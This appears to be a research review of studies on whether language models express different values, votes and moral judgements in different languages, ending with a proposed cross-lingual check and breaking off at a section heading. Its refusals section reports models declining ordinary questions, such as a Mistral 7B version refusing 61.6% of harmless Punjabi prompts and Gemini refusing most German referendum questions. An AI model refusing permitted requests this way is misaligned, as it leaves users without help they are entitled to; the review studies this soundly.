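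GPT-4o approved all 119 rewrites. Two people checked 50 of them, and one rejected a single rewrite while the other rejected four. One rewrite left out the list of statements the question asked about, so nobody could have answered it.

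## Do models express different values in different languages?

Models sometimes express different values in different languages, depending on the model, the topic and how researchers measure the difference. GPT-5.4 voted almost identically on Swiss referenda in four languages, while Mistral Large changed its vote between languages on half of them. Other evidence comes from opinion surveys, invented dilemmas and real conversations.

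### Survey questions

In 2024, Moore and colleagues found that models with at least 34 billion parameters were fairly consistent across English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They measured inconsistency with a variant of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With two possible answers, such as support and oppose, this measure reaches about 0.46 when a model completely reverses its answer.

They also report that models were at least as consistent as people. That comparison doesn't cover translation, because the human participants answered only in English.

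In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) asked more than 30 models with downloadable weights ten questions from the European Values Study in eight European languages. Human translators had prepared the questions for the survey itself. Only seven models gave their most common answer more than 40% of the time, twice the rate expected by chance, and those seven answered 14 more questions.

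Each question had 5,760 versions, covering the eight languages, every order of the five answer options, and small changes of format, such as numbering the options instead of lettering them. For each version, the researchers recorded the most probable option, without sampling. The variation within a language therefore comes from changes in option order and format rather than chance.

They then calculated how much knowing the language reduces uncertainty about the answer. This is the mutual information between language and answer, which equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the answer distributions in the eight languages. With answers grouped into agree, neutral and disagree, it averaged from 0.19 bits for Llama 3.1 70B, the lowest of the seven models, to 0.35 bits for Qwen2.5 7B, the highest. Language accounted for between a sixth and a third of the uncertainty in each model's answers.

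There are large differences between questions that the averages don't show. The table lists the four most language-sensitive questions and three of the least sensitive. The divergence is an average over the seven models, and the last column counts the languages in which each answer was Qwen2.5 72B's most common.

| Statement | Divergence (bits) | Most common answer, by number of languages |
|---|---|---|
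| People need a job to develop their talents | 0.56 | 3 agree, 4 neutral, 1 disagree |
| Children have a duty to care for ill parents | 0.43 | 5 agree, 2 neutral, 1 disagree |
| Work should come before spare time | 0.39 | 3 neutral, 5 disagree |
| People have a duty to society to have children | 0.38 | 1 agree, 7 disagree |
| Homosexual couples are as good parents as others | 0.15 | 8 agree |
| Taxes should go towards preventing pollution | 0.14 | 8 agree |
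| Employers should prefer men to women | 0.12 | 8 disagree |

Labat and colleagues suggest that training models to be harmless may have produced the agreement on discrimination and the environment, while leaving attitudes to work and family more dependent on language. They acknowledge that incomplete alignment between languages could also explain the pattern. So could translations that are slightly stronger or weaker than others. Each question had only one wording per language, so the experiment can't separate the effect of wording from that of language.

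The order of the answer options mattered about as much as the language. In four of the seven models, knowing the order reduced uncertainty slightly more than knowing the language did. Labat and colleagues conclude that language matters more, but they use a normalised measure that divides by a larger number for order, because there are 120 possible orders and only eight languages. Normalising is a reasonable precaution, since a variable with more values can seem more informative by chance, but the normalised result doesn't mean that changing the language changed more answers.

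### Political proposals

Weeber and colleagues found few differences between five Western European languages, using 239 statements from voting advice websites. They began with 15 models and kept the six whose answers were most robust to changes in wording. Averaged over all the statements, the models' answers in the other languages did not differ significantly from their answers in English. But the models supported environmental protection significantly more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

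The study may have missed some smaller differences. Weeber and colleagues compared languages within one model using a Kruskal–Wallis test, which treats the statements in each language as a separate set rather than as translations of one another. Some statements get far more support than others, and this variation can hide a small shift that affects all of them.

Similar answers in every language don't prove that the languages share one set of opinions, because separate sets could happen to agree. Weeber and colleagues tested this by training two small models, Phi-3.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, to prefer left-wing or right-wing answers, using only statements from English-language party manifestos. If the models had separate opinions in each language, only their English answers should have moved, but their answers moved in all five languages. After training, the only significant difference between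 languages was in the right-trained Llama's answers on the welfare state.

The Swiss referenda produced much larger differences, although Barmettler used newer and more capable models. The table shows how often each model voted the same way in all four languages, and how often it voted yes in each language, when given only a short official summary of the proposal.

| Model | Same vote in all languages | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh |
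|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Command A | 77.1% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

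Qwen and Grok have the same consistency score, but Qwen's is more impressive because Grok votes no on nearly everything. If Grok's votes in the four languages were unrelated but kept the same yes rates, all four would still match on about 61% of proposals, compared with about 12% for Qwen.

The differences between the models' German and French answers don't resemble those between German- and French-speaking Swiss voters. Barmettler compared the gap between the models' answers on each referendum with the gap between German- and French-speaking cantons. The correlation was −0.23 and not statistically significant, though with only 48 referenda the test could easily have missed a weak relationship.

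### How refusals affect Mistral's score

Mistral gave no usable answer to 42% of the Romansh questions, or about 20 of the 48. Barmettler excludes unusable answers and counts a proposal as consistent if the remaining answers agree. For those proposals, Mistral's answers therefore had to match only across the other languages.

The published figures show that this makes a large difference. Mistral voted yes on eight proposals in German and no on about five in Romansh, so its votes in the two languages could have matched on at most 13. But its 50.0% consistency score means 24 proposals counted as consistent, so at least 11 of them had no Romansh vote. If a refusal counted as a different answer from a vote, Mistral's consistency would be at most 27%.

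Refusals also affect the yes rates. The 82% for Romansh represents 23 yes votes out of 28, and would fall to 48% if all the refusals counted as no. Still, refusals can't explain the whole difference between the languages. With 23 yes votes in Romansh and eight in German, Mistral must have voted yes in Romansh and no in German on at least 15 proposals.

It is less clear that these reversals have much to do with values. Romansh has only about 60,000 regular speakers, so Mistral probably saw little of it in training and may have misunderstood some of the proposals. That explanation is less plausible for Llama's 94% yes rate in Italian, a much more common language.

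### Dilemmas and ratings

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 224 short scenarios in English and Russian. In each scenario, the model had to choose between two defensible actions. Half of the scenarios contrast sacred with secular values, and half contrast obedience with emancipative values such as autonomy and equality. A model's score is the share of its choices on the secular or emancipative side.

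Changing the language moved scores by an average of 0.036 on the secular scale and 0.029 on the emancipative scale, out of a maximum possible change of 1. The largest shift was 0.071, for DeepSeek V3.2. The shifts were well above sampling noise, since repeating the questions in one language never moved a score by more than 0.0013. But the researchers used a temperature of zero, which keeps sampling noise low.

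A better test is whether the shift would probably recur with different scenarios. When Didenko and colleagues treated each scenario as one observation, only two of the 22 shifts were significant at the 5% level, and neither was significant after they corrected for multiple tests. DeepSeek's shift of 0.071 wasn't significant even before the correction, although it was a net change of about eight scenarios out of 112. It would have been significant if all the changed answers had moved in the same direction, so some must have moved the other way. The average therefore understates how much language affected the model's answers.

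Ten of the 11 models gave more emancipative answers in Russian, which suggests the shift isn't random. But the emancipative or secular option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automatic check could identify it, and the order of the options never changed. A model that simply chose the second option slightly more often in Russian would therefore seem to have more emancipative values in that language. A slant in the Russian translation could also have moved all the models in the same direction.

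Changing the language had little effect on how the models ranked. The correlation between the English and Russian rankings was 0.90 on the emancipative scale and 0.79 on the secular scale. In an earlier study with six models, five languages and different questions, the same group found that one model's answers often differed more between languages than different models' answers did within one language. The difference in results may come from the change in method or from the choice of languages and models.

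Ratings can reveal shifts in degree that a choice between two options would miss. In an informal test, two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and its mini version) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) rated sensitive topics from 0 to 100 for their importance and value to society, 20 times in each language. In Arabic, the models generally rated homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion lower, and they rated religion higher. Their ratings of gender equality, democracy and free speech changed less.

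This test covered only a few topics and four languages, and the translations may not have preserved the exact meaning. A single number is also a crude summary of a judgement. The results indicate a general tendency, but they don't establish that a model has a coherent set of values for each language.

### Advice and other free-text answers

In *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, the journalist Piper (2025) put 15 questions based on the World Values Survey to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Some called for agreement or disagreement, and others for advice. Human translators put the questions into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, and Piper asked each one three times in every language.

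Most answers were very similar. In every language, the models told a woman whose husband had hit her that it wasn't her fault, and they rejected the view that men make better leaders than women. Answers to open-ended questions varied more. When someone asked how to reassure a sister who was worried about a protest, DeepSeek was encouraging in English, but in Chinese it reliably suggested alternatives to protesting. In both languages, ChatGPT gave advice on protesting.

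Cultural explanations for such differences don't always fit the evidence. When asked which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT put good manners first in Chinese and tolerance and respect first in English, but DeepSeek consistently put tolerance and respect first in Chinese. Three answers per language are also too few to distinguish a modest difference from random variation.

Piper noticed that Claude, in a chat window, reasoned in English before answering in the language of the question. If other models do the same, this could help explain why their answers were so similar. Labat and colleagues did not let their models reason before choosing an option.

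### Real conversations

The largest study, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026), examined 309,815 conversations in which people had asked Claude for something subjective. The sample included roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of three models and 20 languages. A version of Claude recorded which of 339 values, such as encouragement, accuracy or harm reduction, appeared in each response. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user had expressed.

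The researchers looked for values that tended to appear together and used them to construct four scales, or axes:

- Deference or caution
- Warmth or rigour
- Depth or brevity
- Candour or execution, meaning openness about uncertainty or a focus on delivering a polished result

Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, with more affirmation, humour and polite language. It expressed the most rigour in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English.

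The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that the four axes capture only 15% of the variation in expressed values that remained after the researchers controlled for task, topic and the user's values. The other 85% lies in patterns that the axes don't describe. Language explains only part of the variation along the axes, so the 15% doesn't measure how much language affects Claude's behaviour.

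Anthropic describes the differences between models as small compared with the variation between conversations. On the first axis, for example, Sonnet 4.6 was 0.38 standard deviations more deferential than Opus 4.7. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a Sonnet conversation would be more deferential than an Opus conversation in about 61% of randomly chosen pairs. A difference of that size between languages would be hard to notice in one conversation but could matter across millions of them.

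The controls matter because people ask for different things in different languages. If Hindi speakers asked for emotional support more often than Russian speakers, Claude would seem warmer in Hindi even if it responded to identical requests the same way in both languages. Controlling for task and topic removes much of this problem, and controlling for the user's values helps with differences between the users themselves, such as greater warmth among speakers of one language.

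But the users still weren't asking identical questions. When two people want feedback on a business plan, one plan may be better than the other, or one person may ask for blunt criticism while the other is obviously nervous. Anthropic suggests that a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker might come away with different impressions of the same plan, but the study didn't submit one plan in both languages to test this.

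The labels may also depend on language. The Decoder reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the study, assigned the labels. Anthropic checked for bias using 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but couldn't rule it out. For example, a labeller might count a routine polite phrase in Hindi as a sign of warmth.

Even if the differences are entirely real, most of them concern how Claude treats the user rather than which policies or moral positions it favours. Claude could be warmer in Hindi than in Russian and still give the same answer about euthanasia in both.

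### Refusing is also an answer

A model that opposes a proposal in one language and declines to discuss it in another treats speakers of the two languages differently. Many studies lose this information because of how they handle refusals. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes two common approaches, treating a refusal as missing data or scoring it at the midpoint of the scale. The argument for the midpoint is that a user who gets a response covering both sides will come away with a neutral position.

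How we score refusals can create or remove a difference between languages. Suppose a model rates a policy 8 out of 10 whenever it answers, but refuses half the time in English and never in Hindi. If we leave out refusals, the average is 8 in both languages. If we score them as 5, the English average falls to 6.5. The model gave the same rating in both languages but gave it half as often in English, and neither English average shows this. If we count refusal as a separate answer, the divergence between the languages is 0.31 bits, compared with zero when refusals are left out.

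Refusal rates can vary widely with the language of the question and the amount of information provided. In Barmettler's experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the German questions and 54% of the Romansh ones when given only the short summary, which is why it doesn't appear in the table of votes. With the full booklet, its refusal rate in German fell to 13%. Grok's refusal rate in French rose with more information, from under 9% with only the summary to between 50% and 73%. Barmettler also cites a 2025 finding by Urman and Makhortykh that Google's Bard refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English.

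Models don't consistently refuse more, or less, in languages with less training data. Piper's models often refused borderline questions in English and French but answered them in Hindi, Arabic and Chinese. But in the informal rating test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all 20 times in Hindi and answered in the other languages. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, reports that one version of Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi.

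Refusals are much rarer on medical questions. In *HealMed* (2026), which tested models in nine languages, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of open-ended questions and GPT-4o refused 0.44%. About 14 of GPT-4o's 16 refusals were in Swahili or Zulu.

These rates aren't directly comparable, because researchers define refusal differently. *HealMed* counts only explicit refusals that contain no useful information. Barmettler also counts ambiguous replies and replies several paragraphs long, so some of Mistral's Romansh refusals may have been attempts to discuss the proposal. In GYROval, most of the missing answers were blank or unreadable. Unlike a deliberate refusal, which reflects how a model handles a topic, a blank reply may only show that the model has trouble with the language or the format.

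### Why do the studies disagree?

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from what they measured. Weeber's and Didenko's teams looked mainly at average positions, while Barmettler compared individual votes. DeepSeek's votes on the referenda differed between languages on nine of the 48 proposals, but changes from yes to no largely cancelled out changes from no to yes, so its yes rate stayed between 54% and 60% in all four languages. A study of averages would have found almost no difference.

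How closely two languages are related does not reliably predict how similar a model's answers in them will be. Weeber's team tested only Western European languages and noted that Chinese or Arabic might give different results. Piper included Chinese and Arabic and still found mostly similar answers. But Llama's answer was yes on 54% of the referenda in French and 94% in Italian, although the two languages are closely related and the same government issued the official texts in both.

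Poor machine translation can't be the main explanation for the differences between languages either. Moore's team found fairly consistent answers to questions translated by GPT-4, while Labat's team found clear differences on some questions with human translations. Machine translation may still affect particular results, and human translations can have faults too.

A forced choice can hide or exaggerate differences between languages. It hides differences in emphasis, such as DeepSeek's greater caution about protests in Chinese. It can also exaggerate a small change, because a slight shift can change which side an almost evenly divided model chooses. Moore and colleagues found that most models were somewhat less consistent in open-ended answers than in multiple-choice ones. They compared related questions within one language, so this doesn't show that open-ended answers also differ more between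 languages.

Larger models generally answer more consistently, but they aren't always less sensitive to language. In Labat's study, the average divergence between languages for Qwen2.5 models was 0.35 bits at 7 billion parameters, 0.24 at 14 billion, 0.20 at 32 billion and 0.28 at 72 billion. In the informal rating test, the two larger models varied more between languages than the two smaller ones, although with only four models this could easily be chance. All of Barmettler's models were their developers' flagships, yet their consistency ranged from 50.0% to 97.9%. Among flagship models, differences in training probably matter more than size.

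Models usually answer less consistently on contested topics. Moore and colleagues found that Llama 3 gave perfectly consistent answers to related English questions about women's rights, but its answers about euthanasia were close to maximally inconsistent. However, consistency may depend on how settled the model's answer is rather than on how much people disagree. For example, many people object to same-sex parenting, but the models in Labat's study supported it in nearly every language.

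Answers on a topic can also be consistent across languages in one study and vary in another. In Labat's study, the models' answers supported spending taxes on preventing pollution across languages, but in Weeber's, the answers differed most clearly by language on environmental protection. Labat's questions were mostly about general principles, while those on voting advice websites are often about particular policies. A model's answers can support protecting the environment in every language but differ between languages on whether a specific measure is worth the cost.

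## When does a difference in expressed values mean that the values are unstable?

If a model supports a policy in French and opposes it in Spanish, the two questions may not mean quite the same thing. The answers may also differ by chance, as they might if someone asked twice in French, or the model may have adjusted them to the people likely to be asking. If none of these explains the difference, the remaining explanation is that the model's values are unstable. More than one explanation can be true at once, and the table shows what would support each.

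| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Wording | Another good translation removes or reverses the difference, or rewording the question within one language has a similar effect |
| Random variation | Repeated runs in one language differ by as much |
| Adaptation to the audience | Naming the audience has the same effect as changing the language, and the answers move towards that audience's views |
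| Instability | The difference survives new wordings and more samples, and still follows the language when the audience stays the same |

### Wording and chance

Levy Yeyati and colleagues used the Political Compass, an online test that scores people from −10 to 10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). They first ran the experiment with the official English, Spanish and French versions, then repeated it with new Spanish and French translations, with reworded questions in all three languages, and with a different political test.

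Four or five of the ten possible pairs among the five models reversed order on each axis between English and Spanish or French. But one model caused all four reversals on the economic axis in Spanish. Mistral Large was the most right-wing of the five in English and the most left-wing in Spanish. Other reversals involved near-ties. GPT-4o and Mistral were only 0.06 points apart on the social axis in English, so repeating the test in English might have reversed them too.

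The largest shifts are unlikely to be due to chance. Levy Yeyati and colleagues resampled the questions to check whether each shift depended on just a few of them. Every shift that passed this check at the 95% level was more than twice its standard deviation across the four runs.

The table shows how far each model's score moved from its English score in two of the comparisons. Negative numbers mean more left-wing or more libertarian answers.

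| Model | Spanish, economic: official | New translation | Reworded | French, social: official | New translation | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.1 | +2.7 | 0.0 | +4.2 | +3.5 | +3.8 |
| GPT-4o | −0.1 | −0.6 | −1.9 | −2.4 | −2.0 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.0 | +0.6 | −1.5 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| Mistral Large | −1.7 | −1.2 | −1.6 | −2.0 | −2.3 | −1.7 |

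The French social shifts kept their direction in every version, although some are too small to mean much. The Spanish economic shifts were far less reliable. GPT-3.5 moved more than two points to the right with both translations but not at all with the reworded questions, while Qwen moved to the left only with the reworded ones.

Much of this change happened in English. Rewording the English questions moved four models' economic scores 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right, which made their Spanish scores look more left-wing by comparison. A difference between two languages depends on the wording in both, so checking only the translation isn't enough. But the questions were reworded by machine-translating them into German and back, which may have changed the meaning of some. A careful rewording might have had less effect.

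Retranslation mattered less. Across all the comparisons, 12 of the 13 shifts that had passed the resampling check at the 90% level or better passed again with the new translations. Scores on the second political test also differed between languages, but often for different models. GPT-3.5's rightward shift in Spanish disappeared, while GPT-5.2 and Qwen now moved clearly to the left. Levy Yeyati and colleagues conclude that a political score describes a model, a language and a questionnaire together. That seems right, and it means one translated questionnaire can't show that a model's political values are unstable.

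### The language of the question and the language of the reasoning

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, varied the language of a moral dilemma independently of the language in which the model reasoned about it. They used 847 English dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 Chinese dilemmas rewritten in the same form. They tested 13 models but could run only nine in all four combinations of English and Chinese, because two didn't reason in Chinese when instructed and two don't produce separate reasoning.

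Suppose a model blames the writer of the dilemma at these rates:

| | Reasons in English | Reasons in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the dilemma in English | 50% | 42% |
| Reads the dilemma in Chinese | 47% | 40% |

Changing the reasoning language moves the rate by 8 points in the first row and 7 in the second, for an average of 7.5. Changing the language of the dilemma moves it by 3 points in the first column and 2 in the second, for an average of 2.5.

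In the experiment, the reasoning language had an average effect of 7.2 points on the English dilemmas, and the language of the dilemma had an effect of 3.5. The effects were almost the same on the Chinese dilemmas, at 6.9 and 3.3 points. Translating the dilemmas with Google Translate instead of a language model didn't change the pattern, so one translator's errors can't explain it.

However, changing the reasoning language did not reverse more individual verdicts than changing the dilemma's language. On the English dilemmas, the two changes reversed about the same number, and on the Chinese dilemmas, changing the reasoning language reversed fewer in seven of the nine models. It had a larger effect on the average because its reversals went more in one direction, while those caused by the dilemma's language mostly cancelled out. The finding that reasoning language matters twice as much therefore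 applies to how severe a model is overall, and doesn't show which change is more likely to alter the answer to a particular dilemma.

Most models were more lenient when they both read and reasoned in Chinese. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refused to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she took a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English and took their side in Chinese. To see whether such changes reflected different moral priorities, Li and colleagues estimated how much considerations such as harm, loyalty and authority affected each model's verdicts. The ranking of these considerations stayed similar across the four combinations of reading and reasoning language, with an average correlation of 0.88. Overall severity changed much more than the ranking did. A model can therefore reverse many verdicts between languages while keeping similar moral priorities.

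Language may not be the only cause of the leniency. The prompt told models to be "a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", which assigns an identity as well as a language. The Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long as the English reasoning, and verdicts tended to be more lenient when the reasoning was shorter. Some models often ignored the instruction to reason in English. Among those that usually followed it, the reasoning language had 1.6 times the effect of the dilemma's language on the Chinese dilemmas, compared with twice across all models.

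### Is the model adapting to its audience?

If a model is more lenient in Chinese because it is applying standards that Chinese speakers share, its judgements should match theirs. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One Model, Many Morals*, using 13 models of up to 70 billion parameters and moral judgements collected from people in six languages. Agreement, measured by an F1 score where 1 is perfect, was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

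These results are hard to reconcile with successful adaptation, but they don't show that the models applied English speakers' values in Hindi. If a question has two possible answers and each is right half the time, a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.33. The Hindi score may therefore reflect poor comprehension or a fixed preference for one option.

A second test gives better evidence because it used the same dilemmas in every language. The dilemmas were originally Chinese, and Chinese annotators supplied the answers. Models agreed with the annotators slightly more often in Russian and English than in Chinese, which is not what we would expect if a question in Chinese led them to apply Chinese norms. The result was similar for the Swiss referenda, where differences between the models' German and French votes didn't follow those between German- and French-speaking voters.

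A model might still be adapting its answers to the speaker but relying on a poor stereotype. One way to check is to describe the speaker in English and see whether the answers change as they do in the other language. Won and Hu ran a similar test in which eight models chose between confronting someone, withdrawing and taking a less direct approach. The models chose confrontation 34.1% of the time in ordinary English and 28.8% of the time in the 12 other languages. When told in English to answer as a native speaker of one of those languages, they chose it 32.3% of the time, so that instruction reproduced only about a third of the shift.

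The persona also changed the style of the advice in ways that the language itself did not. When the models played native speakers of another language but wrote in English, they used more positive and sociable words than when they wrote in that language, but gave less concrete advice and less help with planning. An English persona is therefore a poor substitute for testing a model in another language. Won and Hu didn't compare either kind of advice with advice from real speakers, so we don't know which is closer to what real speakers would say.

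This test of adaptation is incomplete because the persona describes the adviser rather than the person asking. A model might change its advice more if the user mentioned living in Seoul. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Helwe and colleagues in which changing the language spread models' political positions about two and a half times as widely as assigning them a nationality did. The questionnaires were machine translations, so faulty wording may account for some of the difference. Li and colleagues also told models to answer in Chinese while applying English moral standards. This reduced the effect of language but didn't remove it, which suggests that models do adopt different standards in Chinese, but that this explains only part of the effect.

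### Should values depend on language?

Researchers and developers disagree about whether the language of a question should affect the answer, especially on moral and political questions.

One argument for keeping values constant across languages is that users can't object to differences they can't see. A French speaker normally doesn't know what the same product tells Spanish speakers. Levy Yeyati and colleagues argue that a company therefore faces little pressure to treat its users alike, and may put most of its effort into English, where most audits and public scrutiny take place. They have no evidence about how companies divide that effort.

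Another argument is that some protections shouldn't depend on local opinion. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) compares models with Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") populations. It examines whether models that match other populations more closely violate human rights more often, and concludes that developers need to reflect global diversity while protecting those rights.

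On the other side, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) warns that models could make cultures more alike. A search engine shows people existing opinions, but a model writes its own advice, which may favour personal autonomy over family obligation or religious duty. If that advice is the same everywhere, it could push people in more collectivist societies towards Western values.

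In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize models whose values stay the same across languages. They asked two American and two Chinese models about 281 statements from a debating website, in English and Chinese. Each model's values changed little with the language but resembled those of the country where it was developed. Negru and colleagues see this consistency as a failure to adapt to users that risks imposing one culture's beliefs as if they were universal, though many researchers would count it as a success. Their main comparison probably exaggerates the contrast between the two countries, because it includes only statements on which the American and Chinese models disagreed.

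Training a model to be consistent across languages can also damage its knowledge of local cultures. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, applied four methods of aligning languages to a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. All four raised its average accuracy on general academic questions in six languages but lowered it on questions whose answers depend on local culture. One method raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on the academic questions and lowered it by 3.4 on the cultural ones. These questions test knowledge rather than values, but a model that has lost knowledge of local customs is unlikely to give good advice about them.

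Much of the dispute depends on how well a language identifies a community. Even within one country, some people reject the majority's views. In the informal rating test, models tended to rate homosexuality lower in Arabic. A gay Arabic speaker may therefore get a less sympathetic answer because of the language they used, even if the lower rating looks like cultural sensitivity. The case for adaptation is much stronger when users say which community or tradition they want advice about. If a model infers a user's values from the language alone, it will often be wrong.

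Developers' policies combine the two positions. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) calls for AI that reflects local norms and values, but allows localisation to change only the language or tone of ChatGPT's answers, not the substance or balance of the facts. OpenAI's bans on helping with severe harms, such as persecution and mass surveillance, apply everywhere. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic hopes that Claude's values will stay fundamentally stable while its tone adapts to the context, but accepts that what is appropriate on divisive subjects may vary between cultures.

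The constitution doesn't specify how values should vary between languages. After finding that Claude was warmer in some languages and more rigorous in others, Anthropic said it wasn't yet sure how much of this variation was desirable. Claude may be following the conversational norms of each language, or it may be closer to its intended behaviour in some languages than in others. Anthropic suggests that deciding how Claude's values should vary would require weighing the views of each language's speakers.

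### Tone, contested opinions and core commitments

The dispute is easier to handle if we separate a model's tone, its opinions on contested questions, and its core commitments, such as opposing violence against a spouse. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, draw a related distinction in a test of whether models can judge the values in a text. They expect an answer to take a firm position on issues with a legal, scientific or ethical consensus. On other issues, they expect it to include several perspectives and respect local laws and feelings.

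| What differs between languages | Example | How to treat the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Feedback is warmer in Hindi than in Russian | Acceptable if the substance is the same |
| Contested opinion | The model says that people have a duty to have children in one language and denies it in another | Acceptable if it follows an audience the user has named, but a sign of instability if only the language has changed |
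| Core commitment | The model condemns domestic violence in one language and excuses it in another | A fault, whatever the cause |

Limited evidence suggests that models' core commitments vary less across languages than their opinions on contested questions. Answers about domestic violence in Piper's study and about sex discrimination in Labat's changed little with the language, while answers about work and family duties in Labat's varied much more. The distinction is therefore useful for deciding which differences to investigate first, but neither study tested enough serious moral questions to show that core commitments hold in every language.

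A difference in tone can also be a difference in substance. If a model gives much warmer feedback on a weak business plan in Hindi than in Russian, the Hindi speaker may go ahead with a plan that the Russian speaker would abandon. If the model advises an English speaker to confront someone and a Korean speaker to take a less direct approach, the difference also goes beyond tone, because the model is recommending different actions.

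A model can also describe the disagreement on a contested question without taking a side. Under the constitution, Claude should by default give balanced information on political questions and avoid unsolicited opinions. A model that followed this policy could mention different local arguments in each language without favouring different conclusions.

The hardest problem is deciding which commitments are core. Chen and colleagues allow a consensus to be regional, and note that people may treat LGBT issues as a matter of individual rights in the United States but as violations of traditional morality in many Arab countries. If a regional consensus were enough, a model might have to take opposite positions in the two places and hold each one firmly. A human-rights standard avoids this, but putting those rights above the local consensus is itself a choice about values. Developers should make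 that choice openly, because they can't settle it by measuring consistency.

### Consistent values can still be bad or fragile

Consistency doesn't show that a value is good, since a model could consistently defend discrimination. In Negru's experiment, the American models generally agreed that employers should not be allowed to offer unpaid internships, and the Chinese models generally disagreed. If each group gave the same answer in both languages, that consistency would give us no reason to prefer one answer to the other.

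A model can express the same value in every language without holding it firmly, because irrelevant changes may still alter it. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found that the values models express can change with the length of the response and the way people use the model. For example, a model might support free speech in ten languages when limited to one sentence, but favour restrictions in all ten when asked for an essay.

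Qwen-2.5 shows how a narrow test can mislead, because its apparent stability across languages depended on the wording of the questionnaire and the absence of a political role. It was the only model in Levy Yeyati's main experiment for which no shift between languages passed the resampling check. With the reworded questions, its Spanish answers were 1.5 points further left and 1.3 points more libertarian than its English ones, and both shifts passed. Other shifts appeared when the researchers gave it Argentine political identities.

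A consistent answer may not reflect a value. To learn whether Grok opposed the Swiss proposals themselves or simply tended to answer no, a researcher could reverse the question and ask whether voters should reject each proposal. If Grok still answered no, its consistency would come from that tendency.

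## How should a cross-lingual check be designed?

To separate the effects of language, translation and chance, a researcher needs several languages, two versions of the question in each, and repeated answers to every version. This procedure is for factual questions, though most of it also works for questions about values:

1. Choose five languages, including the language of the original version.
2. Obtain two independent translations into each of the other four. In the original language, use the original version and a paraphrase.
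3. Ask each of the ten versions five times, in separate conversations and at a temperature above zero.
4. Count refusals and failed replies separately.
5. Convert the remaining answers to a common form, and group those with the same meaning.
6. Score the answer the user would see by the share of the other answers that match it.
7. Use questions with known answers to set a threshold for each language. The check flags any answer that scores below it.

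### Choosing languages and wordings

If a model handles a language badly, its wrong answers in that language will cast doubt on right answers in the others. The suitable languages vary by model. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 decision models, which return a probability for each option in a fixed list, in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*. In Tamil, the eight models built on Qwen3.8 were 13.6 to 17.8 percentage points less accurate than in English, while the other 17 lost only 2.9 to 5.7 points. A researcher can test the model in each candidate language on about a hundred questions with known answers and drop the languages in which it does much worse.

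Among the remaining languages, it makes sense to pick ones from different families, with different training data, because the model is less likely to have learned the same mistake in all of them. The evidence is mixed. When Feng and colleagues had models write feedback on their own answers, feedback in related languages worked better than feedback in randomly chosen ones. If a question is about a particular place, the set should include a language spoken there, such as Hindi for an Indian sports organisation.

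A cross-lingual check should use a separate conversation for each language. When Diskind and colleagues had a model work through several languages in one response, the answer stayed the same after the first change of language in 99% of cases.

The two translations into a language should come from different translators or systems, since two drafts from one system may share an error. Professional translations need checking too. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) reviewed 144 items from the six professionally translated versions of an exam and found major defects in 38, including fractions that had turned into dates.

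The translation must also preserve the prompt's instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports an English-only experiment in which prompt wording accounted for 2.7% of the uncertainty in a model's exam score. Including one more version of the prompt, which didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, would have raised that share to 70%, because many replies ran too long and got cut off. A translator who drops "answer with one word" could create an equally large and meaningless difference between languages.

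The paraphrase is a control that shows how much rewording alone changes the answers.

### Sorting and matching the answers

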